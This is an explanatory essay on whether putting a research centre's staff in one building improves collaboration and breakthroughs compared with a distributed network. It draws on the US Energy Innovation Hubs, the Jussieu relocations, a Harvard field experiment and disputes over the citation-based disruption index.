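# One site or many: co-location and distributed networks in large research centres

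## What does "under one roof" mean, and why was it expected to help?

A government that pays for a large research centre can gather its researchers in one building, or it can fund groups that follow a common plan from their own universities and laboratories. The budget can be the same either way. The US Department of Energy faced this choice in 2009, when it proposed eight Energy Innovation Hubs. Each Hub would work on a single energy problem, such as making fuel from sunlight, with $25 million a year for five years and the possibility of renewal. Steven Chu, then Secretary of Energy, wanted each Hub's researchers under one roof. His preference raises the factual question of whether people who share a building combine their fields better, and make more breakthroughs, than a consortium spread across many sites.

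### One centre laid out three ways

Co-location means that a team's members work in the same building or on the same small site. A distributed centre is one research programme, with one budget, whose members stay at several institutions. Many centres fall between the two, with a main site and a few outlying groups.

A centre of 100 people has 4,950 possible pairs of colleagues, and its layout determines how many of those pairs share a site. That size is realistic, since the Department of Energy's *Quadrennial Technology Review 2015* put the total staff of the department's battery Hub at 88 and counted the equivalent of 75 to 100 full-time workers at its nuclear simulation Hub.

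| Layout | Where the people work | Pairs who share a site |
|---|---|---|
| One building | 100 at one site | 4,950 (100%) |
| Main site with satellites | 60 at the main site, 10 at each of four others | 1,950 (39%) |
| Even network | 20 at each of five sites | 950 (19%) |

Moving 60 of the 100 people into one building still leaves about three in five pairs at different sites. How much this matters depends on coupling, the degree to which one person's work depends on frequent exchange with another's. Most of the 4,950 pairs will never need to talk. If each of the five groups in the even network has a self-contained task, the 950 pairs who share a site may include nearly all those that do. But if every experiment needs a chemist from one city and a modeller from another, the same layout causes daily inconvenience.

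Layouts can also change over time. Temporary co-location brings distant colleagues together for days or weeks without moving them permanently. The nuclear simulation Hub combined regular gatherings with video links and co-located leaders, and called this a "virtual one-roof".

### Why a shared site was expected to help

The Department of Energy argued mostly from history. Its July 2009 plan, which the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reprinted in *Administration Highlights Proposed DOE Energy Innovation Hubs* (2009), took as models the Manhattan Project laboratories that built the atomic bomb, the MIT laboratory that developed radar, and Bell Laboratories, where the transistor was invented. Chu had done his Nobel-winning physics at Bell Labs, and he hoped the Hubs would copy many of its features, according to *Congress rejects most of Chu's energy Bell Lab-lets* in Physics Today. In *What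 are the Energy Innovation Hubs* (2010), the department said the leaders of those older efforts had understood the need for "close-quarters give-and-take" between basic researchers and technology developers.

This is weak evidence, because the department picked its models for their success and gave no count of single-site laboratories that produced little. One of the models, the Manhattan Project, is also not a clear example of work at a single site. The plan named two of the project's laboratories, Los Alamos in New Mexico and the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, so the whole project had several sites, with co-location inside each.

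Better reasons to take the idea seriously concern what people do when they are near each other. *Understanding effects of proximity on collaboration*, a book chapter on why computers and telecommunications had not matched shared physical workplaces, focuses on two: easier personal interaction and greater awareness of others.

A familiar argument for putting a centre under one roof is that people meet by chance. Two people who share a corridor talk without having planned to. At a distance, somebody needs a reason to call, which rules out conversations whose value neither person could have foreseen. *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (National Academies, 2025) describes a study by Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth of more than 48,000 information technology professionals at a firm in India, who moved from office to home work and then to a hybrid of the two. When staff moved home, they submitted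 as many ideas as before, but the average quality fell. Under hybrid work, the number fell. The researchers attributed part of the decline to the loss of "productive accidents". The study is large, but it is a before-and-after comparison at one firm during a pandemic. It also compares the office with working from home, whereas scientists in a distributed centre still share a corridor with colleagues, though fewer of them belong to the centre.

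A second benefit is that people can pass on tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and mostly learned by working together. A chemist whose thin films come out without cracks may not know which of her habits prevents the cracks, so her written method leaves it out. Someone who stands beside her for two days may notice it. The department did not use the term "tacit knowledge", but its phrase about close quarters expresses a similar idea. This benefit is probably larger for bench work than for simulation, where much of the product is a file that a colleague can open and run. It probably also depends less on a permanent move, since a visitor takes the skill home.

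Researchers who share a laboratory can also see what their colleagues are doing. A researcher can see that an instrument has stood idle for a week, or that a colleague is away and not ignoring her. The Open University course text *Common ground* connects this awareness with common ground, which it defines as the knowledge that collaborators share and are aware that they share. Being aware that knowledge is shared matters because two groups may both know that a batch of samples is contaminated, but if neither is sure that the other knows, somebody has to stop and check. Under the 2009 plan, managers were to have the same awareness. Hub leaders were to follow daily progress throughout the laboratory and shift money quickly, which is harder to do from the monthly reports of five sites.

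Olson and Olson (2000) rejected the popular claim that communication technology had made distance irrelevant. They also pointed out that distant colleagues usually differ in culture, time zone and language. Their argument predates modern video calls, so a funder cannot use it to judge how much of the old disadvantage remains. Their point about these accompanying differences is less dated. Two sites in one city and two sites on different continents are both "distributed", but they should not be expected to have the same problems.

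### What the Energy Department asked for

Under the July 2009 plan, investigators would be "centrally located (one building)", and collaborators at other institutions could partner with the Hub. MIT Technology Review, in *DOE Energy Hubs on the Brink* (2009), reported that the House appropriations committee called the Hubs redundant and faulted the department's planning. Physics Today reported that the final bill funded three of the eight Hubs, at $22 million each instead of the $35 million Chu had requested.

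The department's wording then loosened. By August 2010 each Hub would "ideally" have a central location housing many of its investigators. When the Department of Energy invited bids for the battery Hub in *Energy Innovation Hub* (2012), it still listed a central location among the key elements of good management, but it also asked for frequent virtual meetings "when needed". A task force of the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board, in its *Task Force Report to Support the Evaluation of New Funding Constructs* (2014), summed up the defining characteristics of the Hubs as four:

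- a lead institution with strong scientific leadership;
- a central location;
- state-of-the-art telepresence technology for long-distance collaboration, if the Hub is geographically distributed;
- a strong organisation and management plan.

The central location and the allowance for distributed Hubs are compatible only if "central location" can mean a headquarters. On that reading, a Hub could meet every item on the list with most of its people elsewhere. The U.S. Congress took a similar approach in 2018 in *115th Congress Public Law 246*, treating the single building as a preference, though it had been a design requirement nine years earlier. Under the law, Hubs should work at one centralised location "if practicable", and a consortium that will not do so must submit a communications plan showing how it will keep its work coordinated and integrated.

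A Hub could spend up to $10 million of its first-year award on renovation, leases and equipment, but could not put up a new building. A lead institution therefore had to already have suitable space or find some to rent.

### Distance, institutions and management

Arguments about research centres often conflate how far apart people work, how many institutions employ them, and how well they are managed, although each can vary independently.

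The three Bioenergy Research Centers, which the Department of Energy chose in 2007 to work on biofuels, show that the number of institutions in a centre does not determine how far apart its members work. Each centre received $25 million a year, and the department later counted between 8 and 18 partner institutions in each. Yet the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's task force found only one of them, the Joint BioEnergy Institute in California, consolidated in a single location, while the BioEnergy Science Center, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory led, was "highly distributed". The department had named all three as models for the Hubs, which suggests that people used the idea of one roof loosely. Conversely, a single university can spread one team over several campuses an hour's drive apart.

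Funders need the distinction because physical distance and administrative separation have different remedies. Moving researchers into a shared building brings them closer together, but they still have separate employers, contracts and overhead rates. A single contract simplifies the paperwork without changing where anyone works.

Management is harder to isolate because it is harder to observe. The task force thought the Bioenergy Research Centers were a good example of science carried out within a project management structure, and it made no exception for the distributed one. Its key characteristics for a successful Hub are a high-level energy goal, a coherent research plan, measurable milestones, a strong leader and excellent programme management. The list omits location, although elsewhere the task force insisted that the leader be on site. It also observed that academics lacked experience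 in running large efforts across many institutions. So when a centre in one building does well, its success may be due to the building or to the director.

### The selection effect

That ambiguity is an example of a selection effect, a difference that arises because different people or projects chose each arrangement, and not because the arrangement caused it. Applicants for the energy centres proposed their own geography, and the department selected all the centres through open competitions with peer review. A laboratory with spare space and most of the necessary experts on its staff has good reason to propose one site, while applicants in a field whose experts live in ten cities have good reason to propose a network. The 2018 law adds a second source of selection because it requires the Secretary to consider any existing facilities that a consortium will provide.

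Comparing the average output of single-site centres and networks can be badly misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose that layout makes no difference, and that a centre makes six breakthroughs under an experienced director and three under a novice. Ten centres have experienced directors and ten have novices. Experienced directors find it easier to persuade good people to move, so eight of them choose a single site, compared with two of the novices. The ten single-site centres then average (8 × 6 + 2 × 3) / 10 = 5.4 breakthroughs, and the ten networks average (2 × 6 + 8 × 3) / 10 = 3.6. The single-site average is 50% higher entirely because of the directors. The bias could just as easily run the other way, if the most eminent scientists refuse to move and only networks can recruit them.

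The choice of measure can also bias a comparison between centres. The Department of Energy counted 40 senior investigators at the single-site bioenergy centre, 55 at the highly distributed one and 64 at the third, which was led by a university, although all three had equal budgets. It attributed the differences partly to the participating institutions and their overhead rates. Comparing papers per senior investigator would therefore give the single-site centre an advantage unrelated to co-location.

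Statistical adjustment helps only with measured differences, which don't include how persuasive a centre's director is. Evidence is stronger when researchers don't choose where they sit, for example because offices are assigned by lottery or a move is forced. A simple comparison of three bioenergy centres, or of the five Hubs that Congress eventually funded, doesn't rule out the effects of researchers' own choices and includes too few centres for chance differences to average out.

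### The science of team science

The science of team science, which studies how scientists work in teams, is the field that ought to settle such questions. The National Academies define team science as "collaborative, interdependent research conducted by more than one individual". They distinguish multidisciplinary research, in which each discipline makes a separate contribution, from transdisciplinary research, in which participants integrate and advance the theories, concepts and methods of their disciplines. For a large centre, integration means combining the knowledge of different specialists into a joint result, so a centre can publish many papers from many departments and still achieve little integration.

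Ten years after an earlier National Academies report on the subject, a National Academies committee judged the science of team science "not yet well developed" and underfunded. Much of the research behind current advice comes from studies of teams in general, in organisational psychology and other social sciences, and the committee warned that science teams have features that may limit how far those findings apply to them. Existing evaluations also rely on outputs that are easy to count, especially publications, and give less attention to how a team functions while it works.

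The National Academies found few medium or large studies of science teams, partly because such studies are hard to carry out. Researchers need to follow teams for years and struggle to isolate one variable from the rest. Scientists are often reluctant subjects because they are busy and may doubt the value of surveys and interviews. The National Academies found limited literature even on how office, home and hybrid work affect team performance, a question that matters to far more employers.

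The committee does report one finding that counts against putting everyone in a single building. Citing a 2018 review by Hall and colleagues, the National Academies describe teams that cross disciplines, organisations or geographic distances as "particularly effective", often with greater productivity and scientific impact. The selection effect applies here too, however. Researchers have most reason to accept the difficulties of working with a distant partner when that partner has a lot to offer, so the long-distance teams available to study may have had unusually good prospects from the start.

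## Does sitting closer change who works with whom?

Thomas Allen, a management researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared how often engineers discussed technical matters with how far apart they sat. In *Managing the Flow of Technology* (1977), he reported that contact falls steeply within the first few tens of metres, a relationship researchers call the Allen curve. Colleagues more than about 50 metres apart seldom had a technical conversation even once a week, though some later summaries put the limit at 30 metres.

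Allen later studied a computer manufacturer with scattered sites and found that people were also less likely to phone each other the farther apart they worked, so telephones did not make up for the distance. This makes sense if people mostly phone colleagues they already see.

If the curve is roughly right, "one building" doesn't describe a centre's layout precisely enough, because a centre with 100 people at one address probably still has many pairs of colleagues more than 50 metres apart. The curve also suggests that people may talk casually with a colleague 200 metres away little more often than with one 200 kilometres away.

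Managers tend to seat engineers near the people they need to talk to, so some of the pattern in the curve reflects the seating plan, and the curve can't show whether moving people closer together would make them talk. Kraut, Egido and Galegher published *Patterns of Contact and Communication in Scientific Research Collaboration* in 1988, and in further work in 1990 they set out a causal chain in which people who are near each other meet often, frequent meetings lead to conversations about work, and some of those conversations turn into joint projects. This is plausible, but collaboration can also lead to proximity, as when two chemists with a joint project ask for adjacent offices.

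### Doors, stairs and corridors

Two people can share a building for years and rarely meet. Kabo, Hwang and colleagues (2015), in *Shared Paths to the Lab*, illustrate this with two offices on the same bent corridor. If the corridor has a staircase at each end, each occupant uses the nearer one and they may hardly ever see each other. If both use a single staircase just past one office, the occupant of the other office passes that door several times a day, even though the walking distance between the offices is the same.

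They therefore measured how much two people's daily routes overlap. For each researcher they drew the shortest walking routes linking the person's office, laboratory, nearest lift and nearest toilet, and calculated how much of one person's path lay on another's. The idea comes from a 1950 study of student housing for American veterans, in which Festinger, Schachter and Back argued that new relationships begin with brief, unplanned contacts.

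In two biomedical research buildings at a large American public university, one compact and one long and thin, researchers whose paths overlapped more collaborated more. Ordinary distance measures predicted collaboration only in the long building. This may be because distances in a compact building vary too little to matter much.

*Proximity effects on the dynamics and outcomes of scientific collaborations* (Kabo, Cotton-Nessler and colleagues, 2014) applied the measure to administrative records from two academic research buildings. The study used applications for grants and for permission to work with human subjects or animals, which can reveal joint projects that have not yet produced a paper or never will. Pairs with more path overlap were more likely to start a new collaboration and to win funding for their joint work.

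Neither study observed where people walked. Both relied on the space researchers already occupied, and a dean who expects two groups to work together has good reason to give them neighbouring laboratories. The results are therefore good evidence that distance in metres is a poor measure of proximity, but weaker evidence that changing a building's layout would create collaborations.

### Laboratories that did not choose their neighbours

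Better evidence comes from the Jussieu campus in Paris, home of the Université Pierre et Marie Curie, where asbestos removal forced laboratories to move. Builders had used asbestos throughout the campus, and France banned it from public buildings after a medical report in June 1996. From 1997 a separate public body cleared the buildings section by section, in five waves of relocation over 17 years. Laboratories often had to move at short notice, with little say over where they went.

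Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, reconstructed the location of each laboratory and matched it to 39,527 publications from 1980 to 2010. Laboratory moves brought 383 pairs into the same building and separated 248 pairs. He compared each pair with its own earlier record and used pairs whose distance did not change to account for trends over time. This comparison controls for any fixed reason two laboratories might have for working together, such as a shared subject or a long friendship between their heads.

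Catalini estimates that pairs brought together by the moves became 3.5 times more likely to publish together. The absolute increase was small, because only 0.4% of all pairs published together in a given year. Sharing a building added about 1.5 percentage points to that annual probability (95% interval roughly 0.4 to 2.5 points). If all 383 pairs had shared a building at the same time, five or six more pairs would have published together each year.

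Among laboratories whose floor he knew, Catalini found effects about twice as large for pairs that shared a floor as well as a building, which fits the Allen curve.

Catalini also found that joint papers did not increase until two or more years after a move, and then only gradually. Some of this delay is the time it takes to do research and publish it, so the conversations behind the papers must have started earlier. Even so, a centre with a five-year budget that put strangers in one building to create partnerships would see few of the resulting papers before its renewal review.

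Collaboration did not begin to rise before the moves, so it's unlikely that laboratories had arranged to be placed beside partners they already had in mind. But Catalini states that the moves were not random. His location records are also imprecise, and he could observe only collaborations that led to a publication.

#### Old neighbours and new ones

At Jussieu, simply comparing laboratories in the same building with those in different buildings could give the misleading impression that proximity stopped mattering once the moves began. Before the moves, laboratories in the same building were 2.75 times more likely to collaborate. During the relocation years, this advantage shrank to 14%, which was not statistically significant.

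Catalini attributes the change to the new layout being worse than the one the laboratories would have chosen. The slow build-up of collaboration probably contributed too. Right after a move, many pairs in the same building are strangers who haven't yet started working together, while some pairs in different buildings are old neighbours who still do. A comparison of the energy centres in their early years could mislead in the same way, because most people at a new single-site centre may have only just met.

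#### What the new neighbours displaced

Laboratories that moved collaborated more with their new neighbours but less with the rest of the campus. Catalini looked at the Jussieu affiliations listed on each laboratory's papers. While a laboratory was away from its original location, the share belonging to other laboratories fell by 2.1 percentage points. The share from laboratories in the same building rose by 1.6 points, but the share from laboratories elsewhere on campus fell by 3.7. Most of the decline came from partners the laboratory had never worked with before.

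This result is less certain than the one for pairs, because displacement changed much more than a laboratory's neighbours. Displacement does not seem to have reduced output, though, since displaced laboratories published no less than the others. Catalini suggests that they turned inward because the available neighbours were a poor match. If so, a centre can't expect to become more integrated just by filling a building, and needs to consider which groups it puts next to each other. He adds that unless incentives change, scientists will look first for work that is easy to arrange, which is usually within their own discipline.

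#### Which pairs benefited

For a centre that wants to combine fields, it matters whether proximity connects people who are already similar or people who would otherwise never have met. Catalini used keywords from each laboratory's earlier papers to sort pairs of laboratories by how much they had in common. Sharing a building raised the annual probability of a joint paper by 1.8 percentage points among dissimilar pairs and by 0.6 points among similar ones. He infers that similar laboratories already knew about each other through journals and conferences, so they learned little more about each other by sharing a building.

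The evidence for this is thin, though the finding would be good news for anyone designing an interdisciplinary institute. The estimate for dissimilar pairs was significant only at the 10% level, and the estimate for similar pairs was too imprecise to rule out an equally large effect. The difference between the two could easily be due to chance.

Neighbours also influenced each other's separate work. Five or more years after two laboratories came to share a building, the references they cited were 20% more similar, even with their joint papers excluded. The economist Robert Solow described a similar influence on his own career. He had planned to work on statistics and probability models, but his office was near Paul Samuelson's, and their regular conversations drew him towards "more straight economics". This influence helps a centre, since a chemist who reads what the modellers read is easier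 to work with. Over a longer period, it may also reduce the differences that were the reason for bringing the groups together.

### Ninety minutes in the same room

Harvard Medical School provided a cleaner test in 2012, when it offered up to $800,000 for projects that would apply advanced medical imaging to unmet clinical needs. Every application had to include someone who had attended one of three evening meetings. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues used these meetings for *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, randomly assigning the 402 attendees to rooms of 28 to 43 people. For 90 minutes, the attendees took turns standing beside a poster of their own idea and walking round to see the others.

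Afterwards everyone received a booklet with all the participants' posters and contact details. People who had been in different rooms therefore had the same written information about each other as people who had shared a room, and had missed only the chance to meet there.

When the applications came in four weeks later, 0.28% of the pairs who had shared a room applied together, compared with 0.16% of the pairs who had attended on the same night in different rooms. Boudreau and colleagues report this as a 75% increase. It is based on 19 pairs from the same room and 33 from different rooms. If sharing a room had made no difference, they would have expected about 11 pairs from the same room, so it led to roughly eight extra partnerships.

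With numbers this small, the true effect could be much larger or close to zero. The paper reports a 95% interval of 4% to 112% for the increase, but its main estimate is significant only at the 10% level, so a 95% interval should include zero. Calculating the interval from the paper's coefficient and standard error gives about −10% to 160%.

The shares that Boudreau and colleagues report for each group also make it possible to work out which pairs the meetings affected:

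| Pair | Shared a room | Different rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Same clinical area | 11 of about 820 applied together (1.3%) | 9 of about 2,380 (0.4%) |
| Different clinical areas | 8 of about 5,880 (0.14%) | 24 of about 17,590 (0.14%) |

The whole increase came from pairs who already worked in the same clinical area, such as two neurologists or two cancer researchers. Sharing a room made no visible difference for other pairs. The experimenters also found no larger effect for pairs of one imaging expert and one clinician, although the grant was meant to combine their knowledge.

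The Harvard result seems to contradict the one from Jussieu, where dissimilar pairs appeared to gain more. One possible explanation is that people at the Harvard meetings had only 90 minutes together, while neighbours at Jussieu had years. In 90 minutes, two neurologists can find a shared problem and agree to write a proposal, but a neurologist and a heart specialist may spend the evening explaining their fields to each other. It is also hard to compare how dissimilar the pairs were, since everyone at the Harvard meetings had an interest in medical imaging, whereas the laboratories at Jussieu ranged from mathematics to biology. Both findings also come from dividing an already small number of collaborations, so it's possible that neither pattern would appear again.

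Jacqueline Lane and four of the Harvard researchers, including Ganguli, then varied the opportunities for face-to-face meetings among 15,817 pairs of scientists at a medical research symposium. They used electronic badges to record who interacted with whom, and followed the scientists' later publications. In *Engineering serendipity* (2021) they report that scientists learned from each other and collaborated more effectively when they had some interests in common, but could see each other as competitors when they worked in the same field. If collaboration works best at an intermediate degree of similarity, that would also help to explain why two studies that split their pairs into only "similar" and "dissimilar" could disagree.

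In an interdisciplinary centre, a chemist and a software engineer with nothing in common may need a joint problem, or a colleague who understands both fields, before sharing a kitchen does much to help them work together.

### Starting a collaboration and keeping one going

The evidence so far is about how collaborations begin. Boudreau and colleagues argue that forming a collaboration is a different kind of problem from carrying it out. Forming one is a matching problem: people need to learn who has complementary skills, spare time and a compatible temperament. A staff directory contains little of this information, and it is easier to judge in person. Carrying out a collaboration means producing something together, which requires meetings, transfers of data and samples, and someone to notice when part of the work is late.

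Distance can make it harder both to find collaborators and to work with them. These two effects imply different outcomes when people move apart, and Catalini built his study around that difference. If proximity helps mainly because people find each other, moving neighbours apart should do little damage, since they have already met. If it helps mainly because joint work is easier nearby, separation should undo whatever co-location achieved.

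Separating two laboratories at Jussieu had no statistically significant effect on the probability that they would publish together. Collaboration dipped for about a year around the move and then returned to its usual level, although the later estimates are noisy. Catalini concludes that finding partners was the larger obstacle, and that laboratories that knew each other could keep working together from a distance.

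This result is encouraging for distributed centres, because it suggests that people could meet at one site and later work from several. But the estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with both no loss of joint papers and a serious one. In one of Catalini's statistical models, the number of joint papers is about a third lower after separation, with a 95% interval from a fall of two thirds to a rise of nearly a fifth. His other models give a small increase.

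The separated laboratories were also still close to each other, since no two laboratories in Catalini's measurements were more than about 450 metres apart, a walk of five or six minutes. If the Allen curve holds, that is far enough to end chance meetings, but it hardly prevents two groups from meeting weekly or sharing an instrument. The separations at Jussieu therefore tested what happens when old partners stop meeting by chance, but not what happens when they need a flight to run a joint experiment.

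Even at that distance, separation seemed to reduce collaboration between some pairs. Among laboratories with similar keywords, it lowered the annual probability of a joint paper by about two percentage points, though again only at the 10% level of significance. Catalini suggests that the lost projects were marginal ones, worth doing only while they were easy. Separated laboratories also came to cite less of the same literature over the following years. Two groups can apparently keep writing papers together while losing track of what else the other is reading, which matters for a centre that wants its current project to lead to the next.

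In the Harvard data, pairs who had published together before were about 12 percentage points more likely to apply together than otherwise similar pairs, while sharing a room added about 0.14 points. Only about 40 pairs had published together, and they had presumably chosen each other for good reasons, so the 12-point figure does not measure the effect of a first collaboration. It does suggest that a funder who wants joint proposals quickly will get more of them from established partners than from bringing strangers together.

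Most of the Harvard researchers worked for hospitals with separate owners and managers, several of which share one campus in Boston. Two researchers from the same hospital were more likely to apply together. Once Boudreau and colleagues accounted for that, working on the same campus made no detectable difference. People in the same hospital usually work closer together and also share an employer, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two influences. But it gives some reason to doubt that moving several institutions' staff onto one site would be enough to make them work as one group.

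How much this applies to a large research centre depends on who chooses the teams. Scientists at Jussieu and Harvard were free to pick their partners, and proximity helped them find out who was available. In a centre with a fixed research plan, the director may assign a chemist and a modeller to the same task on the first day. They do not have to search for each other, so sharing a corridor helps mainly with the work itself. Chance meetings are therefore a stronger reason to put everyone in one building when staff are expected to devise projects as they go along than when the projects and teams are already decided.

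## Do distant teams make fewer breakthroughs?

Funders care more about what a centre discovers than about who talks to whom in it. In *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas*, Lin, Frey and Wu (2023) studied 20 million research papers and 4 million patents and concluded that teams spread over several cities are consistently less likely to make breakthroughs than teams in one city. Their conclusion depends on the disruption index, a citation measure used to identify breakthroughs because there were too many papers to read and judge individually.

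### How the index works

The idea behind the index is that a paper which changes its field makes the older work it drew on less relevant. Researchers who build on it afterwards will cite the paper and stop citing its sources. To score a paper, one counts three groups of later papers:

- *i* is the number that cite the paper but none of its references;
- *j* is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references;
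- *k* is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

The index is then

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

Suppose that i = 30, j = 50 and k = 20. Then D = (30 − 50) / 100 = −0.2. Most researchers who cite this paper also cite its sources, so it counts as "developing" existing work. Swapping the 30 and the 50 would give +0.2 and make the paper "disruptive". The score lies between −1 and 1. A larger k moves it closer to zero but cannot change its sign.

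Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, which Lin and colleagues place in the top 1%. The 2001 paper that presented the human genome scores −0.017, in the bottom 6%. *Disrupting Science* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022), a working paper on the same question, gives another low-scoring example, the 1995 experiment that produced a Bose–Einstein condensate from sodium atoms. Later papers nearly always cite it together with the 1924 articles in which Bose and Einstein developed the theory.

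Chen and colleagues find that low score reassuring, but one of the researchers shared a Nobel Prize for the experiment, and most physicists would call it a breakthrough. Prize-winning papers do score higher than others on average. Still, a large centre with a fixed goal, such as making fuel from sunlight, may have more in common with the condensate experiment than with the discovery of DNA's structure. It could succeed by finally doing what earlier work had suggested was possible, and the index would give that a low score.

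The index is also a doubtful measure of integration. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025), which covers 41 million papers, reports that papers drawing on novel sources of knowledge tend to have lower disruption scores, even when compared with other papers by the same scientists. Lin and colleagues instead classified teams by their members' home disciplines and found that mixed teams were slightly more disruptive. So it isn't clear whether combining its fields well would raise or lower a centre's score.

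### How large is the distance effect?

Lin and colleagues called a paper disruptive if D was above zero. By that standard, 28% of papers from teams in a single city were disruptive, compared with 22% when the authors were on average more than 600 km apart. For patents, the share fell from 67% to 55%. Scores above zero are so common that calling them all "breakthroughs" is generous.

Awkward meeting times explain only part of the gap. Among teams in several cities but one time zone, 24% of papers were disruptive, so about two thirds of the fall occurred without any time difference.

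The more serious difficulty is that distant teams differ from local ones in many other ways. They are larger, for example, and more of them are recent. Lin and colleagues added adjustments for such differences one after another, and most of the gap disappeared:

| Differences taken into account | Gap for papers (percentage points) | Gap for patents (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.8 | −7.5 |
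| Team size | −3.8 | −7.1 |
| … and whether the work dates from after 2000 | −2.6 | −7.6 |
| … and field | −2.6 | −5.8 |
| … and who the authors are | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| … and career age, mix of disciplines and closeness of ties | −0.9 | −0.8 |

After all the adjustments, the predicted share of disruptive papers is 20.4% for local teams and 19.5% for distant ones. A centre that published 500 papers could expect 102 disruptive ones if every team were local and 97 or 98 if every team were distant. In the same model, each additional author lowers the predicted probability by 1.5 percentage points, more than the 0.9-point gap between local and distant teams.

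The press coverage gave a different impression. *Collaborating in Person May Spark More Innovative Research*, in Scientific American, reported that the probability of a disruptive paper falls "by roughly a quarter", which is close to the unadjusted figure. The computational social scientist Roberta Sinatra said in *Disruptive Discoveries More Likely between Scientists Who Meet Face to Face*, in Physics Magazine, that encouraging collaboration across institutions and countries is "not necessarily a good idea", but a difference of 0.9 points is weak support for changing how a country funds science.

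Even those 0.9 points may not be an effect of distance. The adjustment for who the authors are compares each scientist's local papers with her own distant ones, so it accounts for differences between people but not between projects. For example, a biologist may pursue her boldest idea in her own laboratory and join colleagues abroad when a study needs more patients than one hospital can supply. Her distant papers would then be less disruptive because they come from a different kind of project, and moving her partners into her building would not make them more so.

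#### A city is not a building

Lin and colleagues treated everyone in the same city as being in one place. A team from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University counts as 0 km apart, since both are in Pittsburgh. Their results therefore can't show whether one building is better than several in the same city. If technical conversation drops off within 50 metres, as Allen found, some of their "onsite" teams had already lost most of its benefit, and sharing a corridor could help more than sharing a city. *Knowledge Independence Breeds Disruption but Limits Recognition* (2025) uses a finer scale with six steps, from a single department to several countries, which at least separates colleagues in one department from people elsewhere in the same city.

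The unit of analysis is also the paper, not the centre. If a distributed centre's five sites each wrote their own papers, they would appear in these data as local teams with no distance penalty, but the centre would have achieved little integration. The penalty applies to papers that people at different sites write together, which are the papers a distributed centre exists to produce.

### Who thinks of the idea

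Lin and colleagues suggest that distant partners carry out ideas together more readily than they come up with them. The researchers collected 89,575 author statements of who did what from Nature, Science, PNAS and PLOS ONE, about two thirds of them from PLOS ONE. They then looked at 21,373 scientists who had published with both local and distant teams.

| Task | Share who took part, local teams | Share who took part, distant teams |
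|---|---|---|
| Conceiving the research | 63% | 51% |
| Writing the paper | 60% | 49% |
| Analysing data | 58% | 50% |
| Performing experiments | 42% | 43% |

Part of these falls arises because distant teams are larger, and each person in a larger team does fewer of the tasks. After adjustment for team size, period and field, the same scientist was 5.4 points less likely to help conceive the research in a distant team and 1.6 points more likely to perform experiments. About half of the scientists in distant teams still helped to conceive the work, so Lingfei Wu exaggerated the finding when telling Physics Magazine that people who move away go "from being the brains of the project to being the muscle".

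Pairs of scientists show a similar but smaller change. The comparison covers 15,294 pairs who had published together both while in the same city and while in different cities. The probability that both scientists helped to conceive a paper was 33.5% when they were in the same city and 28.3% when they were in different cities. Adjustment reduces the difference to about two percentage points.

The difference between local and distant teams was greater when senior scientists worked with junior ones. In local teams, two authors were about equally likely to conceive the research together whether their citation counts were similar or very different. In distant teams, the probability fell from 33% for authors with equal citations to 23% when one had ten thousand times as many as the other. Lin and colleagues conclude that newcomers in distant teams get less practice in forming ideas. However, local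 teams probably include more students working with their own supervisors, so the difference may partly reflect that relationship rather than distance.

These data have the advantage of not depending on the disruption index. But they record credit, which authors negotiate among themselves, and Lin and colleagues do not show that having fewer people conceive the research made teams less disruptive.

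#### An experiment with video calls

Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav came closer to a causal test in *Virtual communication curbs creative idea generation* (2022). They randomly assigned pairs to work together in the same room or by video from separate rooms. Each pair had a few minutes to invent creative uses for an everyday product and then picked its best idea. In the laboratory, with about 600 participants, the video pairs produced roughly 15% fewer ideas that judges considered creative. They found the same disadvantage among about 1,500 engineers in five countries devising new products for a telecommunications company.

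Pairs who worked over video were no worse at choosing among their ideas, and some evidence suggested they were better. This fits the division of labour that Lin and colleagues describe, in which distance does more harm early in a project than later.

Brucks and Levav attribute the loss to partners focusing on the screen. Eye-tracking showed that video partners spent more time looking at each other and less around the room, and they argue that this narrower field of view also narrows the search for ideas. Random assignment rules out the selection effect that weakens the citation studies. However, the sessions were short, and a research idea usually takes shape over many conversations, so 15% is not an estimate of what a distributed centre would lose. A centre could hold meetings in person when people are supposed to come up with projects, and by video when they are choosing between written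 proposals.

### Disputes about the index

Researchers who study citations disagree about whether the disruption index measures disruption at all. In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) argue that growing reference lists distort the index. An average article in Nature had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. The more references a paper has, the more later papers will cite at least one of them but not the paper itself. This increases k and pushes D towards zero, however original the paper is.

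An analysis of 18,644 articles in PNAS tested whether longer reference lists move scores closer to zero. For some years, the journal let authors choose between a normal article and a longer online version. The longer articles had 39% more references but were otherwise very similar, with about the same team sizes and citation counts. Their scores were closer to zero, and the difference in references accounted for the whole gap.

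As Petersen and colleagues acknowledge, this bias does not affect the main result for distance, because Lin and colleagues used only the sign of D, which does not depend on k. But a longer reference list can also change the sign, by turning papers that would count towards i into papers that count towards j. Suppose 100 later papers cite an article, and each has a 3% chance of also citing any particular one of the article's references. If the article has 10 references, about 74 of the later papers will cite none of them and 26 will cite at least one, so D is positive. If it has 40 references, about 30 will cite none and 70 will cite at least one, so D is negative, even though the article's contribution could be the same in both cases.

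If distant teams write papers with longer reference lists, the lists could account for some or all of the remaining 0.9 points. Lin and colleagues did not adjust for the number of references or the number of citations a paper received. Petersen and colleagues criticise both omissions, and also the crude adjustment for time, which separates only papers before and after 2000. This adjustment removed about a third of the gap left after adjusting for team size, and a year-by-year adjustment might have removed more. Petersen and colleagues seem to be mistaken, however, in complaining that the study distinguished only solo authors from teams, since the published models include team size from 2 to 10.

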